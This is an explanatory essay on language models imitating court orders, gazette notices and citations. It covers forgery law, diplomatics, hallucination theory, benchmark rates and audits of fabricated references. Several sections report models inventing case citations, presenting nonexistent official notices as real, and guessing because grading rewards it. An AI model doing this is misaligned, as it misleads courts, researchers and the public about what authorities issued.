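# Language models imitating official documents and the risk of counterfeit records

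## What makes a document an official record

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its makers train it on very large collections of writing, including laws, judgments and government announcements, so current models can write a convincing court order or ministry circular in seconds, whether or not a court or ministry issued one. People request such texts as drafts, as exercises or to deceive, and models sometimes produce them unasked, for instance by citing a judgment that no court gave. These texts have reached courts, academic papers and government offices, and readers have taken some of them as real.

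Whether a text is a counterfeit, a mistake or a harmless draft depends on what makes a document official. This question is much older than computers, and philosophers, archivists and lawyers have worked on it. They largely agree that good wording alone does not make a document official.

A record is a document that a body makes or receives in the course of its business and keeps as evidence of what it did. The issuing authority is the court, ministry or other body with the power to make a given record. Its register is the list or database in which it enters its records, so that anyone with a copy of one can check it. An official genre is a type of document with a fixed form that a public authority uses to act or to announce something. Examples are court orders, government circulars and gazette notices. A gazette is the periodical in which a government publishes official notices, such as new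 regulations and appointments. A docket number is the number a court assigns to a case, under which it files every paper in that case. A legal citation is a short reference in standard form that lets a reader find a particular decision, usually by giving the parties, the year and the court or volume.

### Documents that act

A weather report only gives information, but a court order to leave a flat changes the tenant's position by requiring him to leave a home where he could previously stay.

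The British philosopher J. L. Austin, in the extracts published as *John Austin on performative utterances*, called sentences "performative" if they do something when a person utters them in the right circumstances. His examples include "I do" at a wedding, the words that name a ship as the bottle breaks, and a line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. Writing that line makes the gift rather than describing it. Austin held that a performative succeeds only if there is an accepted procedure, the right people invoke it in the right circumstances, and they carry it out correctly and completely. Otherwise the act is void, which EBSCO's summary, *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, calls a "misfire". Insincerity is a lesser fault, so a promise made in bad faith is defective but still counts as a promise.

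A court order must come from a judge with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that kind of case and those parties. The procedure for issuing one usually ends with entry, when a clerk puts the order on the court's file under the docket number. Courts differ on the details, and some orders bind as soon as the judge speaks them. But a law student who types the same words does not create a binding order.

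John Searle, an American philosopher, extended the idea from single sentences to whole institutions. In his account, such declarations create money, government, property and marriage, and further declarations keep them in existence. Smith (2014), in *Document Acts*, thinks this account overlooks how documents endure. A declaration is over once someone has made it, but a document lasts and can "float free" of the people who created it. Officials can stamp, countersign, amend, register or annul it years later. A title deed creates a property right and a licence creates a permission, and these can last after everyone who was present has forgotten the event.

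Documents last longer than spoken promises, but more can go wrong with them because more people take part (signatories, witnesses, notaries, registrars). Smith includes forgery and falsification among the ways a document act can fail. A document that circulates apart from its maker also needs a lasting link to something outside itself. In Smith's example, a passport's photograph lets an official compare it with the bearer, and the passport number also appears in the immigration service's records. Docket numbers similarly link court orders to the court's files. Anyone can print a plausible number, but the court's file will show no matching order unless the court made one.

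### Authentic, reliable and accurate

According to Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989), the earliest test of a document's authenticity in the ancient world was whether a temple, treasury or public archive held it, regardless of its text. People eventually began depositing false documents in these places so that the forgeries would pass as genuine. In the sixth century, Justinian's law code introduced practical rules for recognising forgeries by their outward form, but only for documents of its own time.

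Diplomatics is the systematic study of how documents come into being, what form they take, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts they state. It grew out of a quarrel between religious orders. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck set out general principles for judging old parchments, applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and wrongly declared it a forgery. His mistake cast doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had come from that monastery, replied in 1681 with a six-part treatise that founded the discipline. He sorted about two hundred documents into categories and examined their material, ink, script, language, formulas, seals and chancery notes (a chancery was the writing office of a king or pope).

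Mabillon studied solemn charters, and a royal or papal chancery was unlikely to issue false information in that form. Scholars could therefore infer genuine origin from correct form, and true content from genuine origin. Once they turned to ordinary records, Duranti writes, they could no longer assume that a genuine document was also true. She also argues that correct form gives no reasonable expectation that a computer printout is genuine, and that only a study of how it was made can settle the question. She was writing about corporate databases in 1989, but the point applies even more to language models, which are good at imitating form.

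The archival scholar Luciana Duranti later separated two properties that people often conflate in everyday speech. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, she calls a record authentic when it is the document it purports to be and nobody has manipulated or replaced it since its completion. She calls it reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it stands for, as a border officer treats a sound certificate of citizenship as the fact that its holder is a citizen. Reliability depends on how the record was made, including whether it has every element the system requires, such as a date and a signature, and how strictly rules governed who wrote it and how. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, collects a similar definition, which makes reliability the sole responsibility of the record's maker. Nobody can add reliability afterwards, so sealing and time-stamping an e-mail written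 under no procedure does not make it more reliable.

The meanings of terms in this field vary. In her 1989 article, Duranti called a document "authentic" if it had the right formal elements and "genuine" if it really was what it purported to be, so a document could be authentic without being genuine. The usage here is closer to her later one. A document is authentic if the body it names really issued it, at the time it states, and nobody has altered it since. It is reliable if what it says is true, which careful procedure is meant to ensure. *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* (Duranti, 2007) sets accuracy beside these two. Accuracy is narrower and here means that the names, dates, figures and quoted words are free of error. The minutes of a meeting can therefore be accurate but unreliable, for example if they report a vote that never took place.

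A document's authenticity doesn't depend on whether its contents are true. Fire and war often destroyed medieval landowners' charters, and without a charter their rights counted as non-existent. Duranti describes how they wrote new charters with the same content and counterfeited the signature and seal. The new charters were not authentic, but what they said about the land was true. An office can also follow every rule and issue an authentic birth certificate with the wrong date of birth.

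### Forgery in law

Criminal law also separates a document's origin from the truth of its contents. Under section 9 of the UK's *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, an instrument is false if it purports to be made by someone who did not make it in that form or those terms, or authorised by someone who did not authorise it. It is also false if it misstates who altered it, or when, where or in what circumstances it was made. An instrument is also false if its supposed maker does not exist, which would seem to cover an order signed by an invented judge. Untrue contents alone do not make an instrument false under this section.

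Lawyers say that a forgery must "tell a lie about itself". *Forgery*, a textbook chapter by Ormerod and Laird published by Oxford University Press, gives the example of a job applicant who lies but forges nothing when he invents qualifications in his own letter, but commits forgery if he writes a reference in his employer's name. An appeal ruling published by ZambiaLII, a database of Zambian law, applied the same principle to a petrol invoice, holding that false statements do not make a document a forgery if it is what it purports to be.

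The Law Commission, whose report led to the 1981 Act, explained that a forged document carries two messages. A forged cheque, for example, conveys that it is a cheque and that the bank should pay a certain sum. Forgery means making the first message false so that someone will act on the second. A faked autograph carries only the first message, so the Commission considered it outside the offence.

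Courts have not settled when a false statement makes a document a forgery. In *Donnelly*, a jeweller signed a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, and the Court of Appeal upheld his forgery conviction because the certificate purported to follow an examination that never took place. The House of Lords then held in *More* that the lie must concern the making of the document, not merely the events it reports. Later courts have disagreed about whether *Donnelly* is still good law. One tried to confine it to documents that nobody can properly make unless certain circumstances already exist. The Oxford University Press chapter describes that distinction as baffling, and it is hard to see what it excludes, since a false claim to hold a degree also presupposes examination scripts that were never written.

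Making a false instrument is a crime under section 1 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* only if the maker intends someone to accept it as genuine and, because of that, to act to their own or another person's prejudice. Prosecutors have to prove both intentions. Prejudice need not involve money, since it covers an official who accepts a false instrument in the course of a duty. The Act also covers informal documents, electronically stored information, and attempts to make a machine respond to a false instrument as if it were genuine.

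The wider term "counterfeit record" here means a document that someone presents as the act of an authority that never issued it, whoever or whatever wrote the text. Like section 9, this definition concerns the document's origin, but it leaves out section 1's element of dishonesty because honest people also pass on false documents.

### Five cases

Suppose a judge signs a ruling that relies on a nonexistent case, perhaps because a lawyer's brief cited it and nobody looked it up. The ruling is authentic and has legal effect until a court corrects or overturns it. But it is unreliable on the point for which it cites the case, and the citation is an invented reference, meaning a model-made citation to something that does not exist. The ruling is not a counterfeit record, since the court it names did issue it. A good reason to prefer *More* is that *Donnelly* could be stretched to cover this ruling,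 on the argument that it purports to have been written after reading a case that nobody could have read. Almost any careless judgment would then be a false instrument.

A model's word-for-word copy of a real gazette notice is harder to classify, because its contents are accurate. In Duranti's scheme, a plain transcription is a "simple copy" with no legal effect, whoever makes it. An official can certify a copy and so give it the force of the original. A copy that someone makes to pass as the original is a "pseudo-original", which is false in law even when its contents are correct. The model's text is at best a simple copy. If someone offers it as the gazette's own publication, it becomes a counterfeit of a true notice, much like the landowners' charters.

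Digital records may have no lasting original, since Duranti says that archives can preserve only the ability to reproduce them. An archive still reproduces the notice from the stored record, whereas the model produces a likely sequence of words that happens to match it in this case. A reader can confirm the match only by comparing the model's text with the gazette.

In many courts, lawyers submit a proposed order for the judge to sign. The judge may adopt the text unchanged, but until then it is a draft. Duranti allows that official drafts that have gone through several rounds of approval are often as reliable as the finished version, but a draft has no legal force. A proposed order is not a counterfeit, because the blank signature line shows that the judge has not signed it. It becomes one if someone forges the signature or tells a bank that the judge has granted the order.

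A court order in a novel may look more official than a proposed order, with a docket number, a seal, and a judge's signature. It is still not a record, and it is not a counterfeit either, because the novelist does not intend anyone to accept it as genuine and that is clear from the rest of the book.

The last case is an invented notice that someone shares as a joke and others then believe, as happened with a notice about driving restrictions in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. Among people who know it is a joke, the notice has the same status as the order in the novel. It becomes a counterfeit record when somebody forwards it in earnest, without the conversation that surrounded it. Under the English statute, there may be no offender. The joker did not mean anyone to act on the notice. The person who forwarded it did not know it was false, and using a false instrument is an offence only if the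 user knows it is false.

### When a text becomes counterfeit

Two texts can have the same words but different status. A proposed order can match a signed one word for word, and a page photographed from a novel can match the page in the book. So the words alone are not enough to tell whether a text is counterfeit. A model's output in an official genre becomes a counterfeit record when someone presents it as issued by an authority, not merely because of its genre.

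A chatbot can write a false document and present it as real in the same reply. This happens if a resident asks whether the city has changed its parking rules and the chatbot quotes an official notice that does not exist. A fraudster who prompts a model to generate a false order, intending to use it, has committed the section 1 forgery offence before showing the order to anyone, assuming that a court would treat prompting a model as making the document.

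There is a serious objection to waiting for presentation. The test in section 9 is what a document purports to be, and a finished order with a real judge's name, a docket number and a signature purports to be an order as soon as it exists. For some documents, the offence requires no intention to deceive. Under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* as Parliament passed it, a person who knowingly has a false passport, cheque or birth certificate without lawful authority or excuse commits an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, compared with ten for forgery itself. Making a counterfeit banknote without authority or excuse is also an offence, whatever the maker meant to do with it, and reproducing any part of a British note, at any scale, requires written permission. The case for such rules is that a good imitation is dangerous once it is in circulation, whatever its maker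 intended, as the joke notice shows.

The list is short, and in 1981 it included neither court orders nor gazette notices. Most of the items on it are things that a stranger at a counter accepts on sight. Birth certificates are on it too, although a clerk can check them against a register, so the lack of anything to check against cannot be the only reason for listing an item. A similar rule for every text in an official genre would also cover novelists who write such texts and law teachers who write specimen orders for their classes. The objection to imitating official documents is much stronger when the imitation is complete, with a real judge's name and nothing left blank. Such a text becomes a counterfeit record only when someone presents it as real, but one person forwarding it without the explanation is enough.

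## How a model produces the form without the record

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the start of a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "IT IS HEREBY", the token for "ORDERED" gets a high probability and the token for "banana" gets almost none. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a complete court order.

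The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model on a huge collection of documents and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise that token's probability. After enough of these adjustments, the model's output has correct spelling and grammar, many correct facts, and the usual layout of each kind of document. Pretraining involves no check against a court's files or any other register. A true statement gets a high probability only because it, or text like it, was common in the training documents. In a second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

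Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, doubt that generating text word by word is the root cause of invented documents, even though a model may begin a sentence that has no true ending. The probability of a whole document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A system that chose whole documents in one step could therefore produce the same inventions at the same rate. They allow that the word-by-word method may add errors in practice, because real models have limited computing power.

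A detail that a model invents tends to persist, because the model's earlier output is part of the text it continues. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models from late 2025. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers.

### Stock phrases and serial numbers

Courts and ministries reuse the same openings, headings and closing formulas for decades, and they publish many documents. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that Thailand's parliament has published 1,031 Acts in the Royal Gazette since 2002, and that the executive has issued 3,299 royal decrees and 4,440 ministerial regulations. A model can probably learn how a ministerial regulation begins and ends from a small fraction of these documents.

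Most of what changes from one document to the next is identifiers, such as the case number, the date, the volume and page, and the name of the official who signed. Their format is regular, but their values can't be worked out from a pattern. For example, a civil case number in a US federal court consists of an office code, the year, the letters "cv" and a serial number. The clerk gives each case the next serial number in line, so nothing about a lease dispute shows that its number ends in 01417 rather than 01418, and anyone who hasn't seen the number has to look it up.

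*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives this example of an invented citation: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

| Part | What a pattern supplies | What needs a fact |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | Courts give this title to many disputes over subpoenas | Whether a case with this title stands at this place |
| 995 | Volumes appear in date order, so a number just under 1,000 suits 1993 | Which volume holds the case |
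| F.2d | The usual abbreviation for the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints federal appeal decisions | Very little, once the court and year are fixed |
| 348 | Any number of three or four digits looks right | The page on which the case appears |
| 352–53 | A few pages after the first page | The page on which the court made the point |
| 2d Cir. | The usual abbreviation for the federal appeals court that covers New York | Which court decided the case |
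| 1993 | A year that agrees with the volume | When the court decided |

Page 348 of that volume is part of a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Every part of the citation has the correct form, and the parts are consistent with one another. The error is that the named case does not appear on the cited page, and checking the citation against style rules would not reveal this.

In a gazette notice, the heading, the opening formula and the order of the clauses are patterns, while the notice number, the date and the signatory are facts. Academic references also combine patterns and facts. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023), a study of references on archaeology and heritage, found that most of the invented references combined the names of researchers working in the field with fragments of real titles and the names of real journals.

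### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts text well must hallucinate at a rate that one can estimate from its training data.

The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For language models, Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to pieces of information instead of words, since many different sentences can state the same fact. If a model is calibrated, the pieces of information that it generates with a probability of about one in a million each also appear, on average, with about that probability in the kind of text it was meant to learn. The same holds at every other level of probability. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who announces the yearly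 average chance of rain every morning also meets it.

The second ingredient is the share of training facts seen exactly once. If a training set contains 10,000 mentions of court orders, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of a particular order, the share is 20%. Statisticians use this share, called the Good–Turing estimate, to judge how likely the next mention is to concern an order not in the set. The estimate works because a mention picked at random from the 10,000 has a 20% chance of concerning an order that the other 9,999 never refer to, so it would have looked new given only those.

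New text would therefore mention an unseen order about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for unseen orders. But the training data does not show which unseen orders are real. Plausible orders that no court made vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to invented ones.

The bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, has three correction terms:

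Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact. If each mention in the example is one document, then n is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the last term is 0.07. With ten million plausible false orders for each real one, the third term is 0.00003. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 13% of the orders it mentions, not 20%. With a million mentions and the same share of single ones, the last term shrinks to 0.007 and the bound rises to 19.3%. (The constants come from a general formula, in which the last two terms are 3e^(−s)/δ and √(6 ln(6/δ)/n). The letter δ stands for the allowed chance that the bound fails, here 1%, and e^(−s) for the largest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods. At 1% the last term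 is really about 6.2/√n, so 7 is a safe rounding.)

Kalai and Vempala assume that all the training text is true, that the world does not change and that the model gets no prompt. They also assume that, after training, every unseen candidate is equally likely to be real and has the same expected frequency. If the frequencies may differ, the third term grows with n, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes empty once the training set is large enough relative to the number of candidates. The candidates have to be whole references, with number, parties, court and date together, because among serial numbers alone, false ones do not greatly outnumber true ones. For example, a docket number within the range that a court used last year almost certainly belongs to some case.

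Kalai and Vempala make an exception to their theorem for references to books and articles, because publications usually turn up many times, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers. They see no statistical need for a model to invent such references, and suspect that invented ones have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store details. By the same reasoning, a landmark judgment that hundreds of later judgments cite falls outside the bound. The bound applies with much more force to a routine order extending a deadline, which may appear only on one court's docket, and to a notice of a minor appointment, which may appear only in one issue of a gazette. Readers are also least likely to recognise these documents.

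A small experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests the same. They asked models about obscure but real items, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about items they had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious, and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers guess that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to make it correct.

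### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general result by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a test that consists of telling the two apart. Any language model can serve as the sorter. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

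error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. If a model cannot sort real case numbers from false ones, and no pattern separates them, then it will also produce false ones when it writes. Spelling follows patterns, which is why current models rarely misspell a word.

The earlier bound also extends to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". This version replaces the share of facts seen once with the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. Its sampling correction is much larger, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. At 10,000 examples the correction is 0.90, so the 20% in the example above gives a bound below zero, which is too low to be informative. At a million examples the correction is 0.12, and the bound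 is about 8%.

Both theorems concern models that match the distribution of their training text, so they do not show that every language model must invent records. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never invents a case, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues describe a better model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." It would predict ordinary text poorly, so it is not calibrated and the bounds do not apply to it. The same is true of a model that looks up a record and gives no answer when it finds nothing.

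Post-training could move models in that direction, and it does reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of naming the right docket number gains 0.05 points on average by answering, and nothing by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the 5% guess loses about 8.5 points on average.

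This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, but some evidence supports it. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked three small open models for case citations without a search tool, then repeated the questions with an instruction not to guess. The share of failed answers that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed for Mistral-7B. The number of correct citations stayed near zero with and without the instruction. Telling a model not to guess can therefore reduce guessing in some models, but it doesn't help them produce the correct citation.

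Some evidence also suggests that models could decline more selectively. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models follow-up questions about references they had just produced. The models often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented references and accurate lists for real ones.

### How often models invent references

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues reported hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about US federal court cases. Those models are now several generations old.

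The best models of late 2026 almost never invent a section of a statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 33 models, without a search tool, 500 questions drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts, then checked the sections the models cited against a database of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of which exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Across all the models, about four in five of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

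A model may cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. The large providers' models scored 0.26 to 0.60 from memory, on a scale where 1 means citing exactly the sections the court relied on.

Statutes are also an easy case. The sections of a law are usually numbered in sequence, so any citation that gives a real law and a low enough number refers to something that exists. A case citation, by contrast, has to match a name to a volume and page. Courts also cite the main codes so often that the codes fall outside Kalai and Vempala's bound. Finally, the test left out citations that its database could not confirm or rule out, including those to ministerial regulations, which resemble gazette notices more closely than the codes do.

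Liu and colleagues sent the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses and counted a citation as invented if no such case exists or if its name and reference belong to different cases.

The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Obscurity cannot fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the Thai results suggest that the best current models would do better, but those results come from a test of statutes and cannot confirm it.

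In a harder test, Chen and colleagues took legal questions from 1,000 US judicial opinions and asked 21 models, without search, to list the authorities that the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the failed answers on this and similar tasks named a specific authority. Some of those authorities may be real cases that the court did not cite, so the figure does not measure how often the models invented one. They also told the models to list citations directly, which encourages guessing.

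Rates for scholarly references are higher, at least in the models tested. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models identical prompts and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The two GPT-5 models in the test had the lowest rates and also gave the fewest references, which is consistent with less guessing. *GhostCite* (2026) reported a wider range across 13 models, from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Hunyuan. Rates vary so much between models that an average would mean very little.

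Few tests use official documents other than judgments. One is the Thai test. Another, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), covers Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, in Arabic and English. Some of its questions ask about provisions that do not exist, and the correct answer is that there is no such provision. No published test seems to cover invented gazette notices or invented archival references, such as the box and folder numbers that archives use to identify letters. Many of these items appear in only one or two places, so the theory gives some reason to expect that models invent them more often than they invent statutes.

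### What search changes

Many assistants can search the web or a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search program adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy a case number from that text instead of having to produce it from memory.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect on questions about scientific research. An automated judge looked up each source a model cited, read it where possible, and decided whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. The judge agreed with human readers on 97% of references and 88% of claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed each check.

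| Model | Wrong reference, no search | Wrong reference, with search | Unsupported claim, no search | Unsupported claim, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 28.1 | 6.4 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 7.0 | 83.9 | 29.5 |

Search removed more than three quarters of the wrong references, but a large share of the claims still lacked support in the source, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Search helped less on legal questions, where the share of claims that failed either check fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, for GPT-5.2. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may represent their sources more accurately.

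Search does not eliminate invention either. In the Thai test, all 13 commercial models invented no sections or almost none when they had a search tool, but six other models that rarely or never ran a search, or could not use what they found, still invented 2.0% to 23.8% of their sections. *GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from online search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited even when they could search the web.

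*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model can also garble a correct search result as it writes it out. This can happen because the model still copies by predicting tokens. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

The remaining errors increasingly involve real sources that the model misquotes or misdescribes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) lists this separately from inventing a source, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes the common failure in legal writing as a confident claim with a citation that does not support it. An evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that earlier commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although sellers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations.

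Liu and colleagues describe a brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a point about defamation that the decision does not contain. Looking the case up in a register would only confirm that it exists, so someone has to read the decision to find the error.

A search tool can also return the wrong version of a real law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed, so a search of today's statutes may return text that was not in force when the dispute arose. They gave 13 open-weight models the current text instead of the version that applied at the time. Scores fell by 0.25 points on a 10-point scale where parliament had amended the section, and by 0.79 where it had repealed the section, leaving no current text.

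## Invented references in research papers

Tests of language models measure how often they invent references on request, but not how many of those references reach print, since authors may notice and delete them first. Research papers are the best place to measure this because each reference names one particular work and a few large databases list most of the research literature, so a program can look up millions of references. Court orders and gazette notices have no comparable central index.

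### 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth archive, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers used a random 10% of those published since 2020.

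Zhao, Wang and colleagues' program searched for the title of each reference in two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It allowed for small differences in spelling and found 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-read titles that the first program had garbled. That left 1.54% without a match. The last step was a search of Google Scholar, where a reference passed if the paper itself was listed or if at least three records cited the title. The check skipped references that give no title, which were 18.2% of the total, according to the team's *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

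An unmatched reference may still be real. It may cite an obscure work, or the program may have misread it. Such failures occurred at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as a baseline and count only the excess as invented. They estimate it with a regression:

U = α + ε(month) + γ(venue) + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. The term γ accounts for lasting differences between the journals and conferences that the references name, since references to some venues are always harder to find. The term ε is the rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022 for the same mix of venues. If the rate was 0.3% then and 0.7% in a later month with a million references, the method would count 4,000 of that month's 7,000 unmatched references as invented, but it could not identify which ones.

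The estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data, were:

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The best-known figure from the study, 146,932 invented references in 2025, is partly a projection. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts up to August and used it to estimate the remaining months, so the total assumes that growth continued. Nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central. That part seems to be scaled up from the 10% sample, since the sample averages about 280,000 references a month and 0.27% of that is only about 760.

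The rise is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. A typical case is therefore one or two false references in a list that otherwise looks sound. The false references can also look familiar because they tend to name prolific researchers. Those whom Zhao and colleagues could identify in invented references on arXiv had on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references.

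### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteers and staff screen submissions before they appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed screening. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

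Moderators at arXiv do not usually check the reference list, and they may not open a submission at all unless its title, its abstract or an automated screen raises suspicion. These figures therefore should not be read as miss rates, meaning the share of counterfeits that a checker accepts as genuine. Most of the rejected papers were probably rejected for reasons other than their references.

The journal figure has a different weakness, since it covers only preprints that a journal accepted. Of 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025, and Zhao and colleagues could use 2,241 of those. If editors rejected some of the unpublished preprints because of false references, the 85.3% does not reflect it. A reference's absence from the journal version also does not prove that a reviewer caught it, because authors cut references when they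 revise. The two figures come from different archives, so multiplying them would not give the share that survives both stages.

Neither figure shows that readers believed the references were real. A false reference can survive because reviewers checked it and were convinced, or because nobody checked it. A small survey in *GhostCite* suggests that references often go unchecked. Of 30 reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted pasting references into their own papers without checking them.

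Some people check for invented references, but they don't always catch them. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about an invented citation to her work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference because he knew that models invent them. He still missed one that the chatbot had added, and the journal's editor queried it, he told a Chinese newspaper in 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026).

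### A much lower count in medicine

That episode led Topaz and his colleagues to audit about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers and published the results in *The Lancet*, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were false, and all 18 named real urologists.

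The increase resembles the one that Zhao and colleagues found, with the same sharp turn in mid-2024, but the rate is far lower. At the end of 2025 the *Lancet* team counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 7,700 references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive in August 2025 is one in 370, a rate about twenty times as high.

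Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz's team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the serial number that PubMed gives each article it lists, and excluded the other 23%. Badalova and Mayr write in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) that the team also accepted references with a DOI, a similar number from publishers. An article that does not exist has no number of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. Most invented references were presumably among the 28.5 million references that the team excluded.

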